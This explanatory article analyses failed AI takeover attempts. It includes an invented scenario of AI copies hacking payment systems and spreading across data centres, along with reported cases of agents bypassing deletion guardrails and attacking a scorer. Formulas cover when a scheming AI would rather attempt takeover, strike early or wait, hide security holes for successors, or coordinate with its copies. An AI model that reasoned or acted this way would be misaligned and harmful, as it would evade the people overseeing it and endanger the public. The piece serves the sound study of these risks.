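# Failed AI takeover attempts that cause serious but recoverable harm

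## What a failed takeover attempt is

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity without people's consent. Discussion of the danger usually centres on successful takeovers, but a failed attempt could also do great harm.

A company runs its software and its accounts with several thousand copies of one AI model, and for a year the copies do the work well. Then, over a weekend, they rent computing power under false names, break into two payment processors to cover the bills and install themselves in data centres in four countries. These are the first steps of a plan to make themselves impossible to switch off and then gain control over governments. Engineers notice on the second day but need until the sixth to shut down every copy, because they have to take whole data centres and both payment systems offline. Hospitals lose access to patient records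 and postpone operations, and about sixty people die as a result. Banks pay wages two weeks late. After a few months everything works again, and people are still in charge.

### Scheming and takeover attempts

The copies' year of good work is an example of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims and behaves well because good behaviour helps it gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes this from milder kinds of deception. An AI that understands how its developers train it might seek high marks in training simply because it wants them, whereas a schemer seeks them to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that standard training methods would make a schemer of an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, has coherent goals and understands its own situation. The estimate covers only scheming, and a schemer might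 never get an opportunity to attempt a takeover.

Some writers use "scheming" more loosely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies it to any misalignment that an AI hides, and its examples include coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and deleted important ones. In Carlsmith's sense, those agents were scheming only if they were seeking power, and deleting files to finish a job is poor evidence of that.

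A takeover attempt is a plan that an AI, or a group of AIs, carries out partly because it expects the plan to lead to control over humanity. An AI that writes a scheme for world conquest into a thriller at a novelist's request has not made a takeover attempt, because it doesn't carry out the scheme. When we say that an AI acts on expectations and aims, we are making a claim about the process that produces its behaviour, and that claim can be false even of a capable system. Carlsmith pointed out in a 2025 essay that a language model may be able to plan even if planning didn't drive a particular output.

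An AI need not be a schemer to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith notes that an AI that cares only about the reward for its present task might try to escape or take over to get that reward. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that an AI could also carry out dangerous steps of a bid for power that never had a plausible chance of working, because it could be expert at hacking but bad at judging whether a given hack serves a larger plan.

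Humanity could also lose control without any AI attempting a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. Passive loss of control might be permanent and very bad, but it involves no plan that anyone could foil.

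### How an attempt can end

A takeover attempt succeeds if it permanently disempowers humanity, whether or not the AI kills anybody. An AI that controls a country for a month and then loses it has failed. A failed attempt is a bounded disaster if it does serious harm, meaning at least roughly a billion dollars of damage or dozens of deaths, but humanity can recover. It is a harmless failure if people stop it before it does serious harm. The invented case is a bounded disaster, but it would have been a harmless failure if an engineer had questioned the false names on the first rental contract and cancelled everything that morning.

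The harm in a bounded disaster includes any harm people cause in stopping the AI. In the invented case, the engineers themselves took the payment systems offline. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out graded responses to an AI that is working against human control. The most drastic is to shut down power and production on a large scale, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. People on life support depend on that power. An aggressive response might therefore turn a small attempt into a large disaster, but holding back might let the attempt succeed.

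It can also be hard to tell when an attempt has failed. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from the later work of removing it, because a contained AI might have left dormant copies on scattered devices and could start again once people relax their precautions. Any judgment that the attempt has failed is provisional until people have removed the AI.

Comparing the outcomes requires conditional probability, which is the chance of an outcome given that an earlier event has happened. Multiplying it by the chance of the earlier event gives the chance that both happen. For example, if there were a 10 per cent chance that an AI attempts a takeover by some date, and a 30 per cent chance that such an attempt ends in a bounded disaster, the chance of a bounded disaster from such an attempt would be 3 per cent (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03).

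Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes six claims that lead from the feasibility of powerful planning AI to an existential catastrophe, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Some comparisons don't depend on the early claims. If a given attempt is three times as likely to end in a bounded disaster as in a successful takeover, that ratio is the same whether attempts are common or rare. The ratio may change from one attempt to the next, however, since people may improve their defences after a failure and AIs may become more capable.

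### Events that look the same from outside

A nurse looking at a blank screen cannot tell whether a takeover attempt or a software fault caused it, and the engineers may not be able to tell either for the first few days.

The cause might be an accident. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in December 2025 an AI agent named Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote the environment behind Cost Explorer, part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect severe harm from such mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing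 works well when there is no adversary. Their forecast covers only severe harm, so smaller accidents could still be common, and investigators would have to rule them out before concluding that an AI had tried to take over.

If a criminal gang had told the copies to rob the payment processors, the hospitals would have suffered the same harm, but the aim would have been the gang's. Shah and colleagues class this as misuse, and they warn that real cases may combine misuse with misalignment. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious human to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. That is still a takeover attempt if the AI acted partly because it expected to gain control. A general who seizes a country with the help of obedient AIs is attempting a coup, but this is not an AI takeover attempt because the AIs are not seeking control themselves.

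Cheating is harder to separate from a takeover attempt, because an AI may break into a system to finish, or appear to finish, its task. *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, covers March to June and describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits when a task was hard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This seems to be a case of cheating, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked.

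Cheating could still grow into a takeover attempt. An AI that wants a good mark could secure it by taking control of the scorer, and could secure that control by taking over the company. If the AI extended this reasoning to controlling humanity and acted on it, it would be attempting a takeover, even if it had only ever wanted a good mark.

### Motive and size of harm

An AI's motive and the size of the harm it causes are separate questions. An AI that blacks out half a continent because it didn't know a cable was worn has done enormous harm, but it hasn't attempted a takeover. A real bid for world control is still a takeover attempt if the AI trips an alarm in the first minute and harms nobody.

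METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) separates the two by sorting its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It examines rogue deployments, which are groups of AI agents running on a company's computers without the company's knowledge or outside its control. METR concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. A rogue deployment is not necessarily a takeover attempt, since an agent could start one only to get more computing time for its assigned task.

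Even if sixty people die either way, the motive matters in practice because it helps to predict what happens next. Carlsmith observes that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive, so contamination may be hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup. An AI that wants power, however, has reason to hide, copy itself and obstruct repairs.

Gruetzemacher bases the choice of response on the same difference. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that cut the connections through which a fault spreads, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. Against an AI that adapts to each countermeasure, Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation. Other classifications leave out motive. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classifies events by how severe and persistent the damage is. That is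 reasonable for planning a hospital's backup generators, but it cannot show how often takeover attempts fail, because it puts accidents and attempts in the same class.

### How much harm is serious, and how much is recoverable

The minimum harm that counts as a bounded disaster is a matter of choice. A billion dollars or dozens of deaths is a convenient threshold, but an attempt that did 900 million dollars of damage and killed nobody would then count as a harmless failure, despite the large loss. In 2021, Carlsmith set the threshold for high-impact power-seeking at a trillion dollars, a thousand times higher, and laws and company policies use thresholds of their own. Moving the threshold changes which failed attempts count as disasters but not the chance of a successful takeover, so an estimate of how often attempts end in disaster means little unless its author states the threshold used.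 Financial losses can also be a poor guide to human harm, since a few days without patient records may cost an insurer very little but seriously harm patients on a ward.

A takeover attempt could release a pathogen that kills fifty million people and still fail, with the survivors in control and able to rebuild. That would be a global catastrophe, but under the definitions used here it would also be a bounded disaster, which means only that recovery is possible. It would not be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or a permanent loss of what humanity could have become. The death tolls of bounded disasters can therefore differ by a factor of roughly a million.

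It may be unclear for years whether recovery is possible. Gruetzemacher proposes judging it by whether governments continue to function and humanity keeps its options open, as well as by the speed of repairs. By that test, an attempt might fail and still leave the survivors unable to recover. This would be an existential catastrophe rather than a bounded disaster, even though no AI ends up in charge. Conversely, a successful takeover might not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith separately estimates the probability that permanent disempowerment by AI would be one.

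### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI is known to have attempted a takeover. The closest to a direct statement on this is in METR's June 2026 progress report, which says that, outside artificial scenarios, METR was not aware of any agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack came a month later, and METR's account suggests it was an attempt to cheat.

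A failed attempt could have happened without becoming publicly known. A schemer hides its aims by definition, and a company might record a harmless failure as a bug. Outside investigators also depend on what companies show them. The four developers in METR's frontier report could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of their information, and they could redact what concerned them.

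There are no known AI takeover attempts, so nobody can calculate how often they cause serious but recoverable harm, as an aviation regulator can calculate a crash rate by dividing crashes by flights. Estimates have to rely on reasoning about incentives, written scenarios, laboratory tests and incidents that resemble part of an attempt.

Laboratory tests provide weaker evidence for loss of control than their headlines suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that an AI might need to escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the paper's authors independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would carry over to real use. The overall finding was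 that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, while the two available studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, and the selection of studies probably favoured striking positive results.

Better research will not remove all of that weakness. A realistic test of whether an AI would seize a power grid has to give it a chance to seize one, which no responsible laboratory will do. The studies also cover systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind the models of late 2026, so their results may understate what current systems can do.

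## Whether an AI would attempt a takeover it might lose

An AI with a possible route to power may still lack a good reason to take it. Many employees could steal from their companies but don't, because they like their jobs or are afraid of getting caught. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. It treats the AI as a roughly rational agent that weighs each possible outcome by its probability and judges its chances of success reasonably well.

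### What an attempt requires

Some AIs could not attempt a takeover, because an attempt requires making plans, acting on them, and keeping to them long enough to finish. An AI must also think of taking over, and it might not, just as a person sent out for coffee doesn't normally consider seizing power to make sure of getting it.

The AI must also have goals about what happens in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then help achieve them. An AI whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

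Developers are already trying to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because an AI that runs a company or carries out a research project has to plan and pursue results. Carlsmith finds the argument less clear for long-term goals, because many useful tasks are short and few customers want an AI that tries to make as much money as possible for them over all of time. But an AI could develop a long-term goal that nobody intended. For example, training it to be harmless might make it want to minimise harm even in the distant future.

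### The five incentives

An AI that meets these conditions will attempt a takeover only if it prefers its favourite takeover plan to its best benign alternative, the outcome it values most among those it can get without attempting a takeover. Carlsmith's framework lists five factors that decide this. His 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* illustrates a version of them with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system.

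Non-takeover satisfaction is how much the AI values its best benign alternative. For the employee, that alternative is carrying on as usual, so her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and her salary.

Ambition is how much the AI values the situation after a successful takeover, leaving aside what it had to do to get there. The employee would have ten million dollars, but she would have to spend it in another country under a false name. This value depends on the kind of takeover available to the AI. Someone who would love to rule a flourishing kingdom might not want one they could win only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

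Inhibition is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing. The employee may want the money but refuse to steal it. The chance of success is the AI's own estimate of how likely its favourite plan is to work. The employee puts hers at about 50 per cent.

Aversion to failed takeover is how much the AI dislikes outcomes where it tries to take over and fails. The employee wouldn't much mind if she failed to get into the payment system and nobody noticed, but she would mind going to prison.

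### The break-even probability

These factors fit into a short formula. Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever its inhibitions cost it. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, B the value of its best benign alternative, and p its estimated chance of success. On average, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F to the AI, so it prefers to make one when

pS + (1 − p)F > B

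Subtracting F from both sides gives p(S − F) > B − F. As long as the AI prefers success to failure, this means that

p > (B − F)/(S − F)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It depends only on the gaps between the three values, so the choice of units and zero point doesn't matter. If B is at least as high as S, the AI has no reason to attempt a takeover even if it is sure to win. If B is no higher than F, the AI has nothing to lose by trying, so any chance of success is enough.

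The numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured these values for any AI.

| Situation | S | B | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has a fairly good alternative and loses it if the attempt fails | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Failure is much worse for the AI than its alternative | 100 | 20 | −80 | about 56% |
| The AI is about to be retired | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
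| Inhibitions halve the value of success | 50 | 20 | 0 | 40% |

In the second row, a harsh penalty for failed attempts lowers F from 0 to −80, which nearly triples the break-even probability. Carlsmith urges great care with this approach, for ethical as well as practical reasons. Raising B, the value of the AI's alternative, to 56 while keeping F at 0 deters the AI about as well.

An AI facing retirement, perhaps because a newer model is about to replace it, has so little to lose that it would break even on a takeover attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success. But Carlsmith points out that ordinary training might leave AIs quite uninterested in a 1 per cent chance of taking over the world if the plan required a lot of lying, stealing and murder. In the formula, inhibitions that strong would bring S down to 1 or below, and the AI would not make the attempt at any odds.

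Inhibitions can matter more than the last row suggests. In that row they reduce only the value of success, but an AI that lies and kills in a failed attempt has still acted against them. If its inhibitions lower the value of both outcomes by 50 points, S falls to 50 and F to −50. With B at 20, the break-even probability then rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

The formula shows whether a change in an AI's values or circumstances makes it more or less likely to attempt a takeover, but not how often AIs will try, because that depends on what they value and what opportunities they get. If an AI estimates its chances accurately, the formula also limits the share of its attempts that should fail on average. An AI that acts only when its chance of success is above 56 per cent should fail in fewer than 44 per cent of its attempts, whereas one that will act on a 1 per cent chance could fail 99 times in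 100.

### When takeover is neither easy nor hopeless

The classic argument for AI risk, which Carlsmith finds in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and in much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, barely depends on such calculations. It assumes an AI that could take over the world very easily, by many different methods and with near-certain success. If p is 1, the condition for an attempt reduces to S > B. The AI's aversion to failure no longer matters, and even a slight preference for having taken over is enough for it to try.

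Bostrom describes an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that this plan would look much less attractive if it carried even a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. Suppose the AI values certainty about its paperclip at 100, its present near-certainty at 99.9, and a failed attempt at 0. A takeover is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent, so a 99 per cent chance isn't enough.

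Inhibitions also restrain an AI less when takeover is easy. An AI with a firm rule against killing could look for a plan that avoids killing, or one that avoids whatever its training has taught it to recognise as killing. If there are thousands of workable plans, it will probably find one. But if it can win only by breaking into data centres and lying to the people who run them, a strong aversion to hacking and lying might stop it.

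It is much less clear what a misaligned AI would do if takeover is not easy. An AI that wants power for some purpose has a reason to attempt a takeover, but its reasons not to may outweigh it. Carlsmith compares this with robbing a local drug store. Someone might have a reasonable chance of getting away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether they try.

Failed takeover attempts that cause serious but recoverable harm would come mainly from AIs that are strong enough to do such harm and have some chance of winning, but could easily lose. A weaker AI with no prospect of winning has little reason to try unless it misjudges its odds, and if it does try, people will probably stop it before it does much damage. The range between such an AI and one that is certain to win may be wide, because it takes far less power to shut down a region's hospitals than to control humanity.

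An AI that cares about the state of the world it would take over has some reason to limit the damage. Suppose its only workable plan would wreck half the world's industry, reducing the value it places on success (S) from 100 to 40. If it values making no attempt (B) at 20 and failure (F) at 0, the probability of success it needs to break even would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. This restraint might not last once an attempt was going badly, because an AI that expects to lose everything no longer has this reason to limit the damage.

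The number of recoverable disasters also depends on how long AIs are able to attempt a takeover without being certain to succeed. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) considers the possibility that progress is so fast that a company's AI goes almost directly from near-perfect control to being too powerful to buy off. There would then be few attempts with uncertain outcomes, and most of the danger would come from successful takeovers. Slower progress gives people more time to prepare, but it also means that more AIs spend longer in a position where they might try and fail.

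Carlsmith argues that the incentives of weaker AIs matter a great deal, even if extremely powerful AIs will arrive eventually, because people may need the weaker ones' help. For example, they could do research on making later systems safe or improve the computer security that has to contain those systems.

### More than one AI

The classic argument usually concerns a single superintelligent AI that can overpower everyone else. Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if progress were extremely fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already be at work around the world, some guarding the new system, and rival developers would have powerful AIs of their own.

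Avoiding a single dominant AI would not make people safe. Carlsmith describes a broader "global vulnerability condition," in which humanity stays in charge only because people manage to restrict what their AIs can do, or because AIs with a real chance of gaining power choose not to seek it. Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligence leads to this condition. People will probably need powerful AIs to guard other powerful AIs, and the guards might join a rebellion or start their own.

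An AI that needs allies may gain less from a takeover than one acting alone, because it has to share the winnings. Suppose an AI values success (S) at 100, not attempting a takeover (B) at 20 and failure (F) at 0. It would break even with a 20 per cent chance of success. If four AIs with different goals had to divide the winnings equally, S might fall to 25 for each of them, and the break-even probability would rise to 80 per cent. The alliance would have to improve their odds a great deal to be worth joining. Copies of one model might avoid this problem if they all wanted the same thing, but not if each wanted power for itself.

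An attempt by one AI could also change the incentives of the others. Once a rebellion has begun, another AI may see a better chance of winning and want a share of the rewards. It may also expect people to tighten their controls on all AIs if the rebellion fails, which would worsen the best outcome it could get without rebelling. Carlsmith suggests that AIs could join in for such reasons without planning it together. A first attempt with poor odds could therefore lead to several more, and together they could do much more harm than the first AI could have done alone. If the attempts came far enough apart, people would have time to deal with one before the next began.

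### Peaceful alternatives

In the comments on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett objected that an AI with poor odds of taking over might do better to bargain, trade or persuade. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of them. A violent takeover is harder and riskier, because the AI has to fight everyone who would lose by it, including AIs with other goals, and it may be shut down if it fails. Barnett adds that most people never face a violent attempt to disempower them, even though they live among others who don't fully share their values.

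Daniel Kokotajlo replied that takeovers need not be violent or unlawful. AIs might create an ideology so infectious that people submit to them willingly. That would still be a takeover attempt if the AIs did it partly to gain control. But a failed persuasion campaign is less likely to close hospitals than a failed cyberattack is. If AIs with poor odds of success turned to persuasion, there would be fewer bounded disasters, though not necessarily fewer successful takeovers.

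Research on the causes of war partly supports Barnett's objection. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model in which two sides can either fight over a stock of resources or agree to divide it. If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each side can expect an average of 40 per cent from fighting (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). Both would do better under an agreement that gave the AI anything between 40 and 60 per cent, because they would be sharing what the war would have destroyed.

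If the two sides disagree about the odds of winning, there may be no deal that both would accept. If the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will want at least 56 per cent of the resources. If people think its chance is only 30 per cent, they expect to keep 56 per cent by fighting and will offer it no more than 44. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war between humans and AIs. People may also doubt that a bargain would last, since an AI that becomes more powerful could demand better terms later.

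Even if both sides agree about the odds, the AI will compare fighting with what people are willing to offer. Another commenter on Carlsmith's framework put the value of a misaligned AI's best benign alternative at close to zero, because its values would have almost nothing in common with ours and people could not commit to sharing the future with it. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion about the default situation, in which people who find that an AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it. If the AI expects this however well it behaves, the threat of punishment gives it no further reason to behave. B is then about equal to F, and the break-even probability is roughly zero. Salib and Goldstein propose to raise B by letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides could gain more from years of small trades than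 from a fight.

How much people would have to offer an AI to keep it from attempting a takeover also depends on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, starts with an AI that values each additional unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer this AI more than half the universe to keep it from trying. The paper recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. In its main example, the value of w dollars to the AI is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which approaches 1 as w grows but never exceeds it. A 50 per cent chance of the universe is therefore worth about 0.5 to this AI. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough.

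In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, Thornley calculated that the same AI, with a salary worth $800 in total, would attempt a takeover only if it put its chance of success above 99.97 per cent. It is less certain that training can produce such an AI. Thornley reported that in experiments on small models, risk aversion carried over from low stakes to high stakes well but far from perfectly, and no experiment has tested stakes as high as control of the universe. Goals that are easy to satisfy also raise the break-even point. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen argues that an AI with only such goals would attempt a takeover only if it thought success was more likely than its developers continuing to satisfy them.

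All these calculations depend on how far the AI trusts people to honour their offers. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will honour an offer worth 60 to it, and expects nothing otherwise, the offer is worth only 6. If a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0, the break-even probability of success then falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent.

An AI would have good reasons to doubt people's offers to pay it for cooperating. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that developers can plant false beliefs in an AI or show it a fake offer to test whether it is misaligned. The AI also has no legal standing to enforce a contract or keep what people pay it, and a company might not have the authority to promise what the AI wants, especially a share of the distant future. The post recommends payments that an AI can check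 at once and that people can't easily take back. Such payments might buy evidence of misalignment or some useful research, but a promise never to attempt a takeover is harder to buy, because people can't check right away that the AI will keep it.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small experiment with real money. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let an older model, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks it didn't want to do instead of deceiving them about those tasks. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. When offered a deal, the model accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the donation. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that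 an offer can change what a model does even without money, although turning down an unwelcome task is a much smaller matter than giving up a chance at world control.

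## Why attempts might come early, and how often they would fail

An AI that would lose if it rebelled today might win in two years, so it seems to have good reason to wait. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, compares such an AI to King Lear's elder daughters, who flatter their father until he has given them his kingdom. An AI that reveals its real goals while people can still retrain it or switch it off defeats its own purpose. An AI that could wait indefinitely would rarely fail, because it would act only when almost sure to win. But an AI's time may be limited, in which case it may act while it is still likely to lose.

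### What an AI could lose by waiting

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that wants something people would find meaningless and behaves well in training only to get high marks. Further training may change what it wants. Its developers wouldn't care if one meaningless goal replaced another, but the AI would see the change as a catastrophe because it would stop working towards its original goal. The company might also abandon the model because a better one has come out or the board has fired the chief executive. According to the post, such outside events are probably less likely in any given year than a change of goals in training. But the AI can do little about them, so even an AI whose goals are safe from change can't wait indefinitely to improve its odds slightly.

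An AI might also act early because a rival could act first. *Wouldn’t weak AI agents provide warning?* describes a hypothetical AI with roughly 70 to 120 per cent of human ability, which knows that its developers are building more capable systems that probably won't share its goals. If the developers intend to discard it after testing, it has only until the test ends to act.

In *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, the blogger yrimon argues that an AI that can't pass its own goals on to a stronger successor has as much to fear from that successor as people do. Such an AI might try to stop the next model even if it would probably fail. For example, a chatbot might urge all its users to ask their politicians to block its replacement. One commenter doubted that an AI would resist further development just because it wasn't sure of keeping its goals, especially if it had been trained only to carry out separate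 tasks for users.

### Acting now or later

Suppose an AI places no value on any outcome except a successful takeover. Let p be its chance of success now and r its chance if it waits. Let q be the probability that it will still be around to try later, with the same goals. If it waits, it has to survive and then win, so its overall chance is q × r. It does better to act now when

p > q × r

If an AI has a 15 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 per cent chance later, but has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a 12 per cent chance overall (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). Acting now gives it better odds, even though the attempt will probably fail. If its chance of surviving is 50 per cent, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance and is the better option. The two options are equally good when its chance of surviving is 25 per cent.

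*Can the AI afford to wait?* describes the same trade-off in words. An AI would compare how fast its goals are decaying with how fast its chances of success are improving to find the best time to act. Suppose it has a 10 per cent risk each month of losing its goals or its opportunity. If its chance of success is 30 per cent now, waiting a month helps only if that chance will then be above 33.3 per cent, because 0.9 × 33.3 is about 30. Once its chance reaches 90 per cent, it can't gain by waiting, because even if success were certain next month, the risk of losing its goals or opportunity first would leave it with a 90 per cent chance overall.

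These examples assume that the AI gets nothing if it doesn't take over. If its break-even probability were 20 per cent, it would not act on a 15 per cent chance of success, however low its chance would be if it waited.

### Whether an AI's goals survive training

The probability q depends partly on how training affects an AI that is only pretending to be well behaved. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines the hypothesis that pretending protects the AI's goals. Because the AI already does whatever scores highest in training, further training might improve its skills without changing its goals.

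Carlsmith is not convinced that the goals would stay fixed. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine continually adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. The altruist might well come out loving neat bricks and caring less about charity. Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's point that nothing in training stops a goal of making paperclips from turning into a goal of making staples, because an AI that behaves well in order to pursue either goal later gets the same marks.

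If training changes an AI's goal, pursuing the new goal may still produce some of what the original AI wanted. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips and expects training to make it want blue paperclips. The changed AI would spend some resources on paint but would still make paperclips.

This can remove the pressure to act early. Take the AI with a 15 per cent chance of taking over now, a 60 per cent chance later and a 20 per cent chance of keeping its goals until then. Suppose that if its goals do change, the changed AI will have the same 60 per cent chance, and that the original AI values the changed AI's success half as much as its own. If its own success is worth 100, waiting is worth 36 (0.2 × 0.6 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 50) and acting now is worth 15. With these probabilities, the AI should wait if it values the changed AI's success at more than about 6 per cent of its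 own.

Carlsmith imagines a company that trains three models a year apart, of which only the last will be able to escape. The first model has a reason to hide security holes in the company's code for the last one to use, but only if the last one will have similar goals. Each model could make this more likely by influencing how the company trains the next, although it would have to do so under monitoring. The models could also end up with similar goals without any interference, if similar training tends to produce them.

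Even an AI that gains nothing by waiting might not attempt a takeover. Carlsmith points out that it could pursue its goal openly during training, say by making a dozen paperclips, and let people catch and correct it. It might also keep behaving well because it expects an escape attempt to fail and lead to heavier retraining.

The AI could also be wrong about how much time it has. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues set out conditions for this kind of deception in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). One is that the AI expects the threat of modification to end eventually. They stress that the AI only has to expect this, and that it may be wrong. An AI may therefore wait for an opportunity that will never come, or act on one that doesn't exist.

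### How often attempts would fail

Suppose an AI attempts a takeover only when it estimates that its chance of success is at least t. If its estimates are well calibrated, so that, for example, plans it gives a 30 per cent chance succeed about 30 per cent of the time, then on average at most a share 1 − t of its attempts will fail.

| Lowest chance at which the AI acts (t) | Largest average share of attempts that fail | Expected failures before the first success, if every attempt has exactly chance t |
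|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | about 0.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 1% | 99% | 99 |

The middle column gives upper limits on how often attempts would fail, because an AI willing to act on a 20 per cent chance of success might have a 95 per cent chance at its first real opportunity.

A rational AI's threshold for attempting a takeover, t, can't be lower than its break-even probability of success, but it can be higher if the AI has time to wait. Suppose an AI would break even at 20 per cent and now has a 30 per cent chance of success. It should wait if it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving until its chance of success reached 80 per cent, because waiting would then give it a 72 per cent chance overall. If its chance of surviving that long were only 30 per cent, waiting would give it a 24 per cent chance overall, and it should act now. A company that announces it will soon retire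 a model might therefore make an attempt by that model both more likely and more likely to fail.

The last column of the table assumes a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. If that chance is 20 per cent, the first success comes on the fifth attempt on average (1/0.2 = 5), after four failures. The number of failures could easily be much lower or higher. There is a 20 per cent chance that the first attempt succeeds, and about an 11 per cent chance of at least ten failures before the first success (0.8 to the power of 10).

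Real attempts would probably not be independent, because people and AIs both learn from failures. People can close the security hole that an AI used. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, from 20 per cent to 10 and then 5, the chance that any attempt ever succeeded would be only about 35 per cent, no matter how many AIs tried. But later AIs may be more capable and may be able to read about what went wrong. If the chance instead doubled from 20 per cent after each failure until success was certain, there would be about 1.4 failures on average before the first success.

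The assumption of independence also fails for copies of one model. If five unrelated AIs each make one attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success, at least one will almost certainly fail. If five copies of one model act together, they make a single attempt. If that attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, there is a 20 per cent chance that people lose control without first seeing a failure.

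### Why the first attempt might succeed

Hubinger expects AIs to act together in this way. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he argues that the advanced AIs of a given period will probably be very similar to one another. In the comments, he says people would get a warning when a deceptive AI isn't sure it can win but has to act because another AI might move first or replace it. If all the deceptive AIs want the same thing and can coordinate, neither possibility is much of a threat to them, so they can wait for the best moment and then act all at once.

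Hubinger gives several reasons why the AIs' goals might be alike. Many of the AIs would be exact copies, and misaligned AIs could influence the training of their successors. Companies also tend to build new models by retraining old ones, which he expects to leave most of a model's goals in place, and even models trained from scratch by the same methods might end up with similar goals. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* suggests instead that developers could make shared goals very unlikely by slightly changing each model's structure and random starting point. If that worked, a coordinated rebellion would be harder, but each AI would have more reason to act before the next one arrived.

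Another commenter argued that the first attempt could succeed even if AI progress was gradual. Suppose AIs' skills improve steadily, but they become good at deceiving people and at judging whether they could yet take over the world before they become good at taking over. AIs that can't yet win will then know it and hide what they want. The first to act will be one that has correctly judged that it can win.

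The commenter compared this to a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain may never see a small, failed mutiny before the real one. The crew's strength and discontent can both grow gradually without warning the captain.

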